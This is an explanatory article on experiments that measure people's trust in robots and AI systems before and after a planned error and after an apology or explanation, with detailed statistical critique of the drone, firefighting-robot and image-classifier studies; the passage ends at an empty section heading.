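# Experiments that track trust in automation before a failure, after it and after recovery

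## What a three-phase trust experiment is

A three-phase trust experiment measures how people's trust in an automated system changes when the system fails. Participants first use the system while it works well. Then it makes an error that the researchers planned, and afterwards it either works well again or gives a response meant to restore trust, such as an apology. Participants rate their trust in every phase, and researchers often also record whether participants keep using the system. The systems have included robots, self-driving cars in simulators, image classifiers and simulated industrial plants.

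The research grew out of a safety problem. People sometimes rely on automation that is failing and sometimes reject automation that works. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit of automation. A visible error can make a person who relied on a system too much start using it too little, so it makes sense to stage such errors in a laboratory.

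### Trust, reliance and what the system can do

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Laboratory experiments can easily lack the possibility of harm, because participants who trust an unreliable machine still go home unhurt. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that 78.3% of the user studies they reviewed put something at stake, mostly points or a performance-based bonus. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that participants in the other studies showed trust at all.

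Reliance is the act of accepting a system's advice or leaving a task to it. It usually follows trust, but other factors also affect it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not switch it on because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. His model needed their trust, their confidence in their own manual skill and their individual biases to account for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the automatic controllers. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* that people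 can also rely on a system they trust little or not at all. Researchers therefore need to record behaviour as well as trust ratings to know both what people do and why.

How much people should trust a system depends on how reliable it is. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. If an error reveals a lasting defect, lower trust is the right response, and an apology that wins the trust back leaves people overtrusting. If the error was a one-off, trust that stays low is undertrust.

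Experimenters can tell these cases apart because they set the system's reliability themselves. Mehrotra and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Miller, consider this control essential for establishing whether a treatment brought trust into line with the system's reliability. Trust ratings allow only a rough comparison, because a rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean that a person expects the system to be right 70% of the time. They mostly show whether trust moved in the right direction. Decisions are easier to judge because the researchers know which pieces of advice were wrong.

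### Why one rating at the end is not enough

Much of the research on trust in AI has measured trust only once. Benk and colleagues examined 128 of the most cited empirical articles from 2000 to 2023, and 88 of them took a single measurement. About a third of the studies in the narrower literature that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed did the same.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call measuring trust only once, at the end, the snapshot view. They illustrate the problem with two trust curves that cross at the moment of measurement. One person may have started out sceptical and warmed to the system, while another trusted it fully until it failed, yet both give the same final rating. A designer would want to treat these two people quite differently but couldn't tell them apart from the rating.

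*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports an experiment with a robot that helps people bathe. Participants answered trust questions three times. Their ratings of the robot's reliability, competence and understandability fell when it began making mistakes, then rose almost to their starting level, even though the mistakes continued. Asking only at the start and end would have missed the drop.

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a similar pattern in a driving study that collected a trust rating at every intersection. Trust built up while the automation worked, dropped sharply once participants saw that it was imperfect, and recovered as it worked reliably again. Participants' initial trust also varied widely, which is a good reason to measure each person's starting point. Without that measurement, a later rating of 5 could be a large drop from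 9 or no change at all.

### The three phases

In the pre-violation phase, the system works, participants learn what it can do, and they rate their trust at least once to provide a baseline. A trust violation follows, which is any event that lowers trust, usually an error by the system. Ratings in the post-violation phase show how far trust fell. Ratings in the post-recovery phase, taken after the system has worked again or given a response meant to repair trust, show how much trust returned.

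In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a compact version with 38 participants. Each played a firefighting game for about 20 minutes with a robot teammate, whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the player called the robot and it did not come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone out of the building, out of the player's sight. Half the participants got the message "I'm busy," and the other half read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points: four before the refusal, one just after it, and four more before the game ended.

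Mean trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 in the group that got no explanation, then rose to 6.21. In the group that got an explanation, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74, then rose to 7.89. The first group's rise is called passive recovery because trust returned without any attempt to repair it. The explanation was an attempt at trust repair, which also includes apologies and promises. It made little difference to the first rating after the refusal, even though players had already read it. The researchers would have concluded that explaining has almost no effect if they had stopped at that rating.

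The timing of ratings also matters because, according to Lee and See, the effect of a fault on trust follows an exponential curve. The effect is largest immediately after the fault, and a residual effect is spread over the time that follows. A rating taken seconds after an error therefore measures something different from one taken ten minutes later, so two studies that both report "trust after failure" may not be comparable.

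### Planned errors in simulated systems

An injected error is one that the experimenter plans. Natural errors are awkward to study because they vary in timing and kind, and a good system may not produce any during an hour in the laboratory. With an injected error, everyone in a condition meets the same failure at the same point, after the same amount of error-free use.

The experimenter also chooses the type of failure. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the system regains its full capability, from chronic ones, which last. Trust declines and then recovers after an acute failure, but with a chronic one it keeps declining until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. A three-phase experiment normally needs an acute failure, so that the system is fully capable again when trust is measured in the last phase.

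Most of these studies use a simulation because making a real robot fail in a real fire would be unethical. Lee and See describe the usual compromise, the microworld, which keeps the essential elements of a real system and removes the complications that would make experimental control impossible. In the firefighting game, players could call the robot only for particular tasks and had to use it for some fires. These rules left little room for reliance to vary, though trust ratings could vary freely. Webb and colleagues also acknowledge that people might behave differently with a real robot. Lee and See cite field studies of autopilots, ship navigation and process plants in which trust mattered too, so it is not just a product of the laboratory.

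The method goes back to a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to Yang and colleagues, the experiment had 60 trials over three days, with a trust rating after every trial and pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault. Lee and See report that it recovered gradually and never quite completely. They suggest this is because people can watch an automatic pump controller at work only while using it, so those who switch to manual control after a fault stop seeing the evidence that would restore their trust. In a later study by Yang and colleagues, 75 people rated a decision aid over 40 trials with far more frequent errors, and failures again changed trust more than successes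 did.

### Comparing phases and comparing groups

Every participant goes through all three phases, so phase is a within-subject factor. Some experiments make no other comparison. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), for example, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. Participants rated their trust at the start, after a success, after a scripted failure, and after the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust recovered by 44% in the delivery task and by 38% in the information-gathering task.

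The design does not show how much of that recovery was due to the apology, because everybody received it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists the absence of a control group because people's answers shift over repeated measurements anyway, as they get used to the setting or as time passes. The players who were told only "I'm busy" regained about half of the trust they had lost. The robots, tasks and scales differ too much for a direct comparison with the construction study, but a recovery of that size can plainly happen without an apology.

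Researchers can solve this problem with a between-subject factor, a condition that differs from one group to another. For example, they assign people at random to a group that hears an apology or to one that does not. Giving each person both treatments in turn would work less well, because each person can experience the system's first failure only once. An experiment with at least one within-subject factor and at least one between-subject factor has a mixed design. Among the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, only 15.2% were mixed, against 45.6% between-subject and 32.6% within-subject. Researchers apply these labels differently, though. Webb and colleagues call their study between-subjects, but it fits the definition of a mixed design because every player gave nine ratings over time.

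The invented mean trust ratings below show what a mixed design can reveal. Participants rate trust from 1 to 10, and the apology comes after the post-violation rating.

| Group | Pre-violation | Post-violation | Post-recovery | Average over phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Apology | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Average over groups | 8.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | |

The bottom row shows the main effect of phase, which is the change in trust over time regardless of group. Trust fell by 4 points and then rose by 2. This confirms that the error lowered trust, but it doesn't show whether apologies helped restore it.

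The right-hand column shows the main effect of group, which is the difference between the groups averaged over all three phases. The apology group trusted the system 1 point more on average. The gap was 3 points at the third rating, but the average includes two ratings made before anyone had heard an apology, so it doesn't measure the apology's effect.

It can mislead even more badly. Suppose the means had been 7.5, 3.5 and 5.5 without an apology and 8.5, 4.5 and 6.5 with one. Every average in the table would stay the same, but both groups would have regained 2 points. The apology would have had no effect, and the people who heard it would have been more trusting from the start.

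What separates the two cases is the phase-by-group interaction, a difference between groups in how much trust changes from one phase to another. For the recovery step in the table it is

(7.5 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 4.0) = 3.0 points,

and with the alternative numbers it is (6.5 − 4.5) − (5.5 − 3.5) = 0. Most researchers who run these experiments want to know whether a treatment changes how trust falls or returns. That is a question about the interaction, and neither main effect answers it.

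*Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* (Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston, 2017) recommends testing the interaction between group and time first, usually with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, and comparing groups at single time points only if that test finds one. With three phases, the follow-up comparisons are necessary because an interaction could come from the drop in trust after the failure, the recovery, or both.

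Skipping the overall test can produce false findings. In one made-up example, two groups of medical trainees differ by 0.91 points on a first test and 0.93 points a week later, and the test of the interaction gives p = 0.950. But the difference is significant the first time (p = 0.037) and not the second (p = 0.116), so looking only at those two results would wrongly suggest that the gap had closed.

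Researchers make the same mistake when they test each group separately and compare whether the results are significant, which is also on Makin and Orban de Xivry's list. Webb and colleagues gave a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the group without an explanation (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 points in the group with one (p = 0.090), and the researchers took this as a sign that explaining helps. But the two falls differ by about half a point. The researchers also used a test meant for two separate sets of people, although the same 19 people in each group gave both scores.

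Their ratings during the game are better evidence that the explanation helped. From the last rating before the refusal to the end of the game, trust fell by 0.06 points in the group given the explanation and by 1.90 in the other, and final ratings were higher with the explanation (p = 0.026). Since the groups had started within 0.2 points of each other, the explanation probably did help, though Webb and colleagues never tested whether the fall in trust differed between the groups.

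## One wrong warning and an apology: the drone experiment

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) reports an experiment on whether an apology helps a drone regain trust after a dangerous mistake. Participants watched films of two house searches in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. Once in each house, it gave the all-clear for a floor that was not safe. Half the participants then heard the drone apologise, and the other half heard nothing. The researchers ran the experiment with 64 civilians and again with 65 soldiers. They published enough averages for readers to check how much of the recovery in trust came from the apology.

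### Two houses and three ratings in each

Kox and colleagues had planned to use virtual reality, but COVID-19 restrictions forced them to run the experiment online. Participants watched about five minutes of video filmed from the point of view of someone walking through the virtual houses. Each house had three floors, and the drone gave one piece of advice at the start of each floor.

On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, either a laser booby trap or a safety ribbon that a colleague had left. Participants then rated their trust for the first time. On the second floor, the drone wrongly gave the all-clear, and the person in the film came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. The thief ran away and the bomb turned out to be a dud, so the scene startled participants without showing any harm. Participants rated their trust again immediately afterwards.

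On the way back to the stairs, the drone blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." On the third floor it gave another all-clear, and participants rated their trust for the last time before they found out whether it was right.

Each rating was the average response to eight statements, such as "The drone provides good advice" and "The drone cares about my wellbeing," on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

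The experiment also tested whether a drone could limit the loss of trust by stating its certainty beforehand. In one house, the drone gave a percentage with its advice, for example 70% for the wrong all-clear. In the other house, a different drone gave the same advice without a percentage. Kox and colleagues call this a 3 (time) × 2 (uncertainty) × 2 (apology) mixed design. Everyone gave all three ratings and met both drones, but each person heard an apology either in both houses or in neither.

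Mean trust followed a similar course in both samples:

| Sample | Before the error | After the error | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Soldiers | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

The drop in trust after the wrong all-clear serves as a manipulation check, a test of whether the planned error had its intended effect. It did, as trust fell by 1.73 points among civilians and 1.48 among soldiers.

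Civilians lost less trust after the error when the drone had stated its uncertainty. They trusted the two drones almost equally before the error, with a gap of only 0.04 points, but afterwards they trusted the one that had given percentages 0.43 points more. This smaller loss of trust was probably justified. A drone that reports 70% certainty should be wrong three times in ten, so a single mistake is hardly evidence against it, while a mistake after an unqualified all-clear is stronger evidence.

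### How much the apology helped

Kox and colleagues report the overall civilian means, the average for each apology group, and the gaps between the groups at the second and third ratings. The remaining group means can be calculated from these figures, with a rounding error of a few hundredths of a point.

| Civilians | Before the error | After the error | Final rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
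| No apology | 4.29 | 2.59 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| Apology | 4.61 | 2.88 | 3.66 | 3.71 |
| Gap | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The apology came between the second and third ratings. Over that step, according to Kox and colleagues, trust rose by 0.80 points in the group that heard an apology and by 0.34 in the group that did not. The phase-by-group interaction is therefore

0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46 points (p = .027).

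Subtracting the gaps gives the same answer apart from rounding (0.74 − 0.29 = 0.45). The reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.87 points. The apology probably helped, but the experiment didn't measure the size of its effect precisely.

The apology group's final trust rating was 0.74 points higher than the comparison group's, but it was already 0.29 points higher before the drone apologised. Subtracting the earlier gap puts the effect at 0.45 points, so using only the final ratings would overstate it by about 60%. Kox and colleagues found that the earlier gap was not significant (p = .164), but it still has to be subtracted because even a non-significant gap can distort a later comparison.

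The main effect of apology is 0.45 points (p = .005). It is nearly the same size as the interaction, but this is a coincidence. Even if the apology had changed nothing and the gap had stayed at about 0.3 points throughout, the main effect would still have been about 0.3 points.

*Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox's doctoral dissertation (2025), includes an earlier study, from 2021, in which 66 people played a virtual military mission with a robot. The robot failed to detect an enemy and then admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the group, it added an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust rose most in the group that got both, but that group still finished with lower trust than the group that got neither, because its trust had fallen further after the error, before the robot had said anything about it.

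Kox concludes from the changes that the full apology worked best. That may be right, but a group whose rating is unusually low by chance will tend to score closer to normal next time, whatever the robot says. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain part of the steep rise. It can't explain the result of the drone experiment, where the apology group had the higher trust after the error. Regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap between the groups, but it widened.

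### What carried over into the second house

People may well be warier in the second house, since a drone has already misled them once. If everyone had started with the drone that gave percentages, this wariness would have lowered trust only in the other drone. Kox and colleagues prevented this by counterbalancing, or varying the order of conditions across participants. Within each apology group, equal numbers started with each house and with each type of drone, so any general change from the first house to the second affected both drones equally.

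Counterbalancing couldn't do the same for the apology. People in the apology group had already heard the first drone apologize when they first rated the second one. An effect of one condition that lasts into the next is called carryover, and carryover from the apology could affect only one of the two groups.

This makes the early gap of about 0.3 points hard to interpret, because the published means combine both houses. With 32 people randomly assigned to each group, chance could easily have produced a gap of that size. But the groups could also have been equal in the first house and 0.6 points apart in the second, because an apology from one drone had made people more generous towards the next. Subtracting the gap is correct if it arose by chance, but if it came from this carryover, subtracting it removes part of the apology's effect and 0.46 is too low.

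Analysing the ratings from the first house alone would settle the matter. Nobody there had heard an apology before the second rating, so any gap at that point must be due to chance. The estimate would be less precise because it would use only half the ratings, but Kox and colleagues could have reported it next to the combined result.

### Trust that came back without an apology

The civilians who heard no apology regained 0.34 points (p = .018), about a fifth of what they had lost. People who heard an apology regained nearly half. If the apology group would have recovered as much as the other group without an apology, more than 40% of its rise was passive recovery.

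This passive recovery is surprising because participants gave their final rating before they knew whether the drone's third piece of advice was correct. Kox and colleagues suggest that each second without a new danger reassured people. The second rating came right after the thief or the bomb appeared, so the shock may also have worn off by the final one. People's answers may also have drifted with repetition, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no group that never saw an error.

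Kox and colleagues deliberately took the last rating before participants saw the third all-clear turn out to be correct, so that the effect of the apology would not be mixed with the effect of good performance. As a result, the experiment has no phase in which the drone visibly works again. It measures how people respond to the apology within a minute or so. The advantage might disappear once they have more evidence about the drone, or it might grow, as the benefit of explaining did in Webb and colleagues' firefighting game.

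It is also doubtful that the drone deserved the extra trust. Its apology mentioned a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection, and nobody had fixed either. Taken literally, the apology was a reason to be more careful about the next all-clear, yet people who heard it became more trusting. Kox and colleagues warn that human-like behaviour can lead people to trust a machine for qualities they imagine it has. The apology succeeded by the usual standard of trust repair, but it may have moved people towards overtrust.

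The ratings don't measure whether participants would have acted on that trust. They watched a film in which the person walked on regardless of what participants thought of the advice, so reliance could not vary. The 2021 robot study came a little closer to measuring reliance by asking people how likely they were to follow each piece of advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.09 for the advice that turned out to be wrong and 4.43 for the next piece of advice. Kox found no sign that regret or an explanation affected these answers, although they did affect the trust ratings. The answers were only stated intentions, because players didn't have to take shelter when the robot advised it.

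### Why the soldiers' result does not show a difference

Among soldiers, the interaction between time and apology was not significant (p = .174). Kox and colleagues conclude that the apology repaired trust among civilians but not among soldiers, and they recommend that designers take an organisation's culture into account. To explain the difference, they report that a few soldiers said in a debriefing that "I was wrong" is a normal thing to say in the military but "I am sorry" is not.

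The explanation is plausible, but the experiment hasn't shown that there is a difference to explain. With p = .174, the data are compatible with no effect and also with a moderate one. Kox and colleagues tested each sample separately and compared whether the results were significant, as Webb and colleagues did with their two groups.

This mistake is common, and statisticians have warned about it for decades. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, describes finding it in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper within a couple of weeks. Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, discusses an experiment like this one, in which a treatment has a significant effect in one group but not in another. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers reviewed 513 neuroscience articles for *Erroneous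 analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) and found 78 that compared two effects correctly and 79 that made this mistake.

The right test puts both samples into one analysis, with sample as a second between-subject factor, and looks at the three-way interaction between time, apology and sample. It asks whether this quantity differs from zero:

(civilians' change with an apology − civilians' change without) − (soldiers' change with an apology − soldiers' change without).

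The first bracket is 0.46. Kox and colleagues could have run the test, since they had already pooled the data from all 129 participants to examine the structure of their trust questionnaire.

A rough version is possible from the published results. When a test compares two groups on a single change, the square root of its F value is the size of the effect divided by its standard error. This gives 2.27 for civilians (F = 5.16) and 1.38 for soldiers (F = 1.897). Suppose the standard errors in the two samples were about equal. The difference between the two effects then has a standard error √2 times as large. If the apology helped soldiers too, the test statistic is

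(2.27 − 1.38) / √2 ≈ 0.63,

or p ≈ .53, which is no evidence of a difference at all. An F value has no sign, however, so the apology could also have slowed the soldiers' recovery. In that case the two ratios add up, the result is about 2.58 (p ≈ .01), and the claim would have real support. Everything depends on the direction of the soldiers' effect, which a p-value can't convey.

The same calculation shows that the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between soldiers and civilians. If the apology had made no difference in the military sample, the statistic would have been 2.27 / √2 ≈ 1.61 (p ≈ .11), which is still not significant. The samples would have had to be considerably larger.

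A significant three-way interaction would still not establish the cause, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be soldiers. All the soldiers were men, but only about half the civilians were. The soldiers were recruited through the Ministry of Defence, and the civilians through social media and online survey services. Kox notes in her dissertation that the soldiers took part in September 2020 and the civilians in March. A more direct test of the cultural explanation would randomly assign only soldiers to a drone that says "I was wrong" or to one that says "I am sorry."

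### When the harm was a choice

The drone's mistakes were equipment failures, but a robot can also lose people's trust while working as designed. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people went on a virtual mission with a robot that left the planned route. Trust fell when the robot didn't explain why and held steady when it did.

A later experiment, *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), compared an error with a deliberate decision to take a risk. In it, 44 students went on two virtual missions with a partner who was supposed to guide them around explosives. The partner was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect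 the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, although it knew this exposed the student to danger.

The drone questionnaire had combined good advice and concern for the user's wellbeing in one score. This time the researchers scored three judgements separately, each from 1 to 5: ability (whether the partner is competent), benevolence (whether it acts in the student's interest) and integrity (whether it is honest and principled).

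| Explanation | Judgement | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner admitted an error, all three judgements recovered, and benevolence and integrity returned almost to where they had started. When it described a choice, students thought somewhat better of its ability but even less of its benevolence. Benevolence rose by 0.7 points (from 3.1 to 3.8) after the admission and fell by 0.5 (from 3.2 to 2.7) after the choice explanation, a difference of 1.2 points. The corresponding difference for ability was only 0.2. Averaging the three judgements would have hidden this, because the gain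 in ability after the choice explanation cancels the loss in benevolence and the average barely moves.

The pattern looked similar for robot and human partners, though with 22 students in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Every condition also included an explanation, so some of the recovery after the error explanation may have happened without it. Such recovery would have raised the benevolence rating, which makes its further fall after the choice explanation more striking.

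Every student heard both explanations, so the order mattered here too. Kox and colleagues counterbalanced the order and checked its effect, a check they hadn't reported for the drone experiment. Averaged over all ratings, trust fell from 3.6 to 3.2 among students who heard the error explanation in their first mission and the choice explanation in their second, and from 3.4 to 3.3 among those who heard them in the opposite order.

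If moving to a second mission lowers trust by the same amount in either order, that drop was (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25 points, and trust was (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 points higher after the error explanation than after the choice explanation. The order effect was therefore larger than the average effect of the explanation, and could have hidden it if the order had not been counterbalanced.

The calculation fails if the carryover is uneven, for instance if people are more suspicious of their next partner after one that knowingly put them at risk than after one with a weak sensor. Comparing only first missions avoids this problem, and in that comparison the error explanation was ahead by 0.2 points, in line with the combined estimate. Both figures understate the explanations' effect because they include ratings from before the partner had explained anything.

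The students had to stay close to their partner throughout and could not refuse its instructions. Kox and colleagues therefore leave open whether people would follow a robot they consider competent but unconcerned about their safety.

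## Changing the system's accuracy in blocks: the image classification experiment

The drone in Kox and colleagues' experiment made a single mistake in each house. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested a longer period of poor accuracy. An AI identified what was in 30 pictures, and the researchers set its accuracy at 80% for the first ten, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. Before the last block, four of the five groups of participants read a message from the AI that was meant to win back their trust.

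The 300 participants rated their trust after each block. They gave their final rating after ten more answers from a system that was working well again. The drone experiment had no such phase.

### Errors people can see and errors they cannot

Half the participants judged shapes and the other half judged animals. In each trial they looked at a picture, and three seconds later the AI gave its answer, for example "I am certain this animal is a Kakapo." They then marked the answer as accurate or inaccurate and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. They got no feedback on whether the AI had been right. The researchers had scripted every answer rather than using a real classifier.

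Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a rectangle or a horse, so participants could notice when the AI called a rectangle a triangle. The other half showed obscure animals, such as the markhor and the perentie, or shapes the researchers had invented, with names like "Scleratice" and "Pyrangle." Participants could not spot the AI's errors on these.

Pictures of familiar items built up or damaged trust, while pictures of unfamiliar items showed how willing people were to follow the AI. Someone who agrees that a rectangle is a rectangle may not trust the AI at all, but someone who accepts its label for a Scleratice has little else to go on. So that wrong labels would not be obvious, the researchers had the AI confuse unfamiliar items only with each other and left out animals whose names describe them, such as the red-shanked douc.

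The manipulation check was convincing. Participants judged the AI's answers correctly for 99.7% of familiar shapes and 90.4% of familiar animals. For unfamiliar shapes and animals, they were right 49.8% and 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. The shapes gave the cleaner test because participants misjudged almost one in ten answers about familiar animals, so they must have missed some errors that the researchers meant them to see.

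An error doesn't violate people's trust if they can't recognise it. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) showed this with a simulated classifier of insects and other arthropods that was right on 19 of 40 pictures. Participants with training in entomology changed their trust according to what they saw. Novices trusted the system more and overestimated its accuracy, and the order of the errors, first or last, had no significant effect on their trust. An experimenter who adds errors to a specialist task therefore needs to check that participants notice them. Pareek and colleagues could check this from the answers to familiar items.

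### Why the good blocks contained a mistake at trial 7

In the first and last blocks, the AI made one mistake, on the seventh of ten trials. Pareek and colleagues put it late because earlier work suggested that a mistake reduces trust more when people have just started using a system. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, trained participants who saw all the errors first still distrusted the system after it stopped making errors. One of them wrote that by then they distrusted the system's outputs.

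Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, also changed accuracy in blocks, but each block was a separate session. The 201 participants used an assistant to look for housing in three sessions within a week. Eight groups covered every possible order of accurate and inaccurate sessions. People whose assistant was accurate only in the first session trusted it more on average than those whose assistant was accurate only in the last (p = .013). When two of the three sessions were accurate, the order made no significant difference.

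One of those eight groups never received bad advice. Pareek and colleagues, like Kox and colleagues, had no such group, so they can't separate the effect of the errors from drift over repeated ratings. Drift can't easily explain the large drop in the middle, but it could explain a small rise or fall between the first and last ratings.

The reported figures also don't match, because one mistake in ten trials makes 90% accuracy, not 80%. Pareek and colleagues don't explain the difference. Most likely, the AI made one mistake on the block's five familiar items, which does make 80%. One participant complained that the AI had misidentified a cow after apologising, so at least that late error was noticeable. Participants would not have noticed if the AI also mislabelled an unfamiliar item, but anyone reanalysing the data would need to know which labels were wrong.

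### A between-subjects label on a mixed design

Every participant rated trust after each of the three blocks, so phase was a within-subject factor. Each task had a 3 (phase) × 5 (message) mixed design with 30 people per group, though Pareek and colleagues, like Webb and colleagues, call their experiment between-subjects.

Trust was the average of 12 questionnaire items on a scale from 1 to 7. It fell during the bad block in both tasks:

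| Task | After the first block (80%) | After the second block (20%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 3.94 | 3.20 | 0.74 |
| Animals | 4.42 | 3.72 | 0.70 |

These falls are modest for an AI that went from mostly right to mostly wrong. Civilians' trust in the drone fell more than twice as far after one mistake, even though it was measured on a shorter scale. But the drone's mistake was dangerous, while a mislabelled rectangle had no apparent consequence for participants. They received $4 for taking part, and Pareek and colleagues mention no bonus for correct answers.

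Comparing each person's two ratings gave a precise estimate of the fall. For shapes, the fall was 0.74 points with t = 11.0, so its standard error was 0.74 / 11.0 ≈ 0.067 points. The standard error would have been about 0.12 if two separate groups of 150 people each had given the ratings. People who gave a high first rating tended to give a high second one, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation between people.

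### What people did after a visible error

Pareek and colleagues used separate analyses for what people did and what they said. For the first, they fitted a mixed-effects logistic model to the 2,250 answers about unfamiliar items in each task, to test whether people agreed with the AI more often when it had just got a familiar item right. A logistic model predicts the odds of agreeing, which is the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing. "Mixed-effects" means that the model includes a separate baseline for each participant, to allow for people who agree with nearly everything; the term is unrelated to mixed designs.

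People did agree more after a visible success. The coefficients were 0.472 for shapes and 0.576 for animals, leaving aside a minus sign that depends on how the researchers coded errors. Raising e to the power of a coefficient turns it into an odds ratio:

e^0.472 = 1.60 and e^0.576 = 1.78.

The published odds ratios, 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals, do not match the coefficients. They match 1 + e^(−0.472) and 1 + e^(−0.576), so somebody probably added 1 to the exponential instead of inverting it. The published confidence intervals contain the same error. It makes the effect look larger for shapes than for animals, when the coefficients show the opposite.

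With the corrected figures, a person who would agree with the AI half the time after a visible error would, after a visible success, agree about 62% of the time for shapes and 64% for animals.

The reported standard errors, 0.034 and 0.064, look wrong too. With 2,250 yes-or-no answers, the standard error of a log odds ratio can't fall below 4 / √2,250 ≈ 0.084. The confidence intervals calculated from the published values (1.50 to 1.71 for shapes and 1.57 to 2.02 for animals) are therefore too narrow. The effect probably still holds, since even the smaller coefficient is more than five times 0.084.

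It is less clear that people were reacting to the item they had just seen. Most of the visible errors came in the bad block, when trust was generally low, and the model as Pareek and colleagues describe it has no term for phase. A person who became more sceptical throughout that block would therefore produce the same result. Some participants said they went by the previous familiar item, but a model that compared trials within the same block would be better evidence. Agreement also measures only whether people followed the AI, not whether they were right to do so.

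### Using earlier trust to predict later trust

For the trust ratings, Pareek and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each phase. The last one predicted final trust from both earlier ratings, from a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust automation, and from the message they had read. For shapes it was

final trust = constant + 0.487 × (first rating) + 0.438 × (second rating) + 0.040 × (general tendency) + effect of the message.

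The message effect compares people who had the same level of trust before they read anything, so it measures much the same thing as the phase-by-group interaction.

The two methods adjust differently for chance differences between groups. Suppose one group happens to score 0.3 points higher than another on the second rating but not on the first. Comparing changes in trust, as Kox and colleagues did with the drone, subtracts the full 0.3. The regression subtracts only 0.438 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13, because a gap that appears in only one of two ratings is partly noise and would have shrunk anyway. If the group scored 0.3 points higher on both ratings, the regression would subtract 0.28. This adjustment accounts for regression to the mean, which made Kox's 2021 robot study hard to interpret.

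Adjusting for earlier trust also makes comparisons between groups more precise. The standard error of the difference between two message groups was 0.182 points for shapes. Without the adjustment, it would have been about 0.27, assuming that final ratings varied as much as the earlier ones. To get the same precision from final ratings alone, Pareek and colleagues would have needed about 65 people per group instead of 30. Recruiting those 175 additional people would have cost much more than taking a baseline rating.

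The coefficients for earlier trust are harder to interpret than the message effects because the researchers assigned messages at random but couldn't assign people's trust after the first block. Pareek and colleagues conclude that trust is cumulative, with trust from one phase influencing the next whatever the AI's accuracy. They may be right, but some people give high ratings to everything, and this alone would make one rating predict another.

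People's general tendency to trust predicted their final trust for animals (coefficient 0.428) but not for shapes (0.040). A direct test shows that the two coefficients differ by 0.388 (standard error about 0.137, p ≈ .005). Kox and colleagues went wrong in the experiment with soldiers by inferring a difference only from one result being significant and the other not. Pareek and colleagues suggest that people relied on their general attitude because they were less sure about the familiar animals, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

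### Which message restored trust

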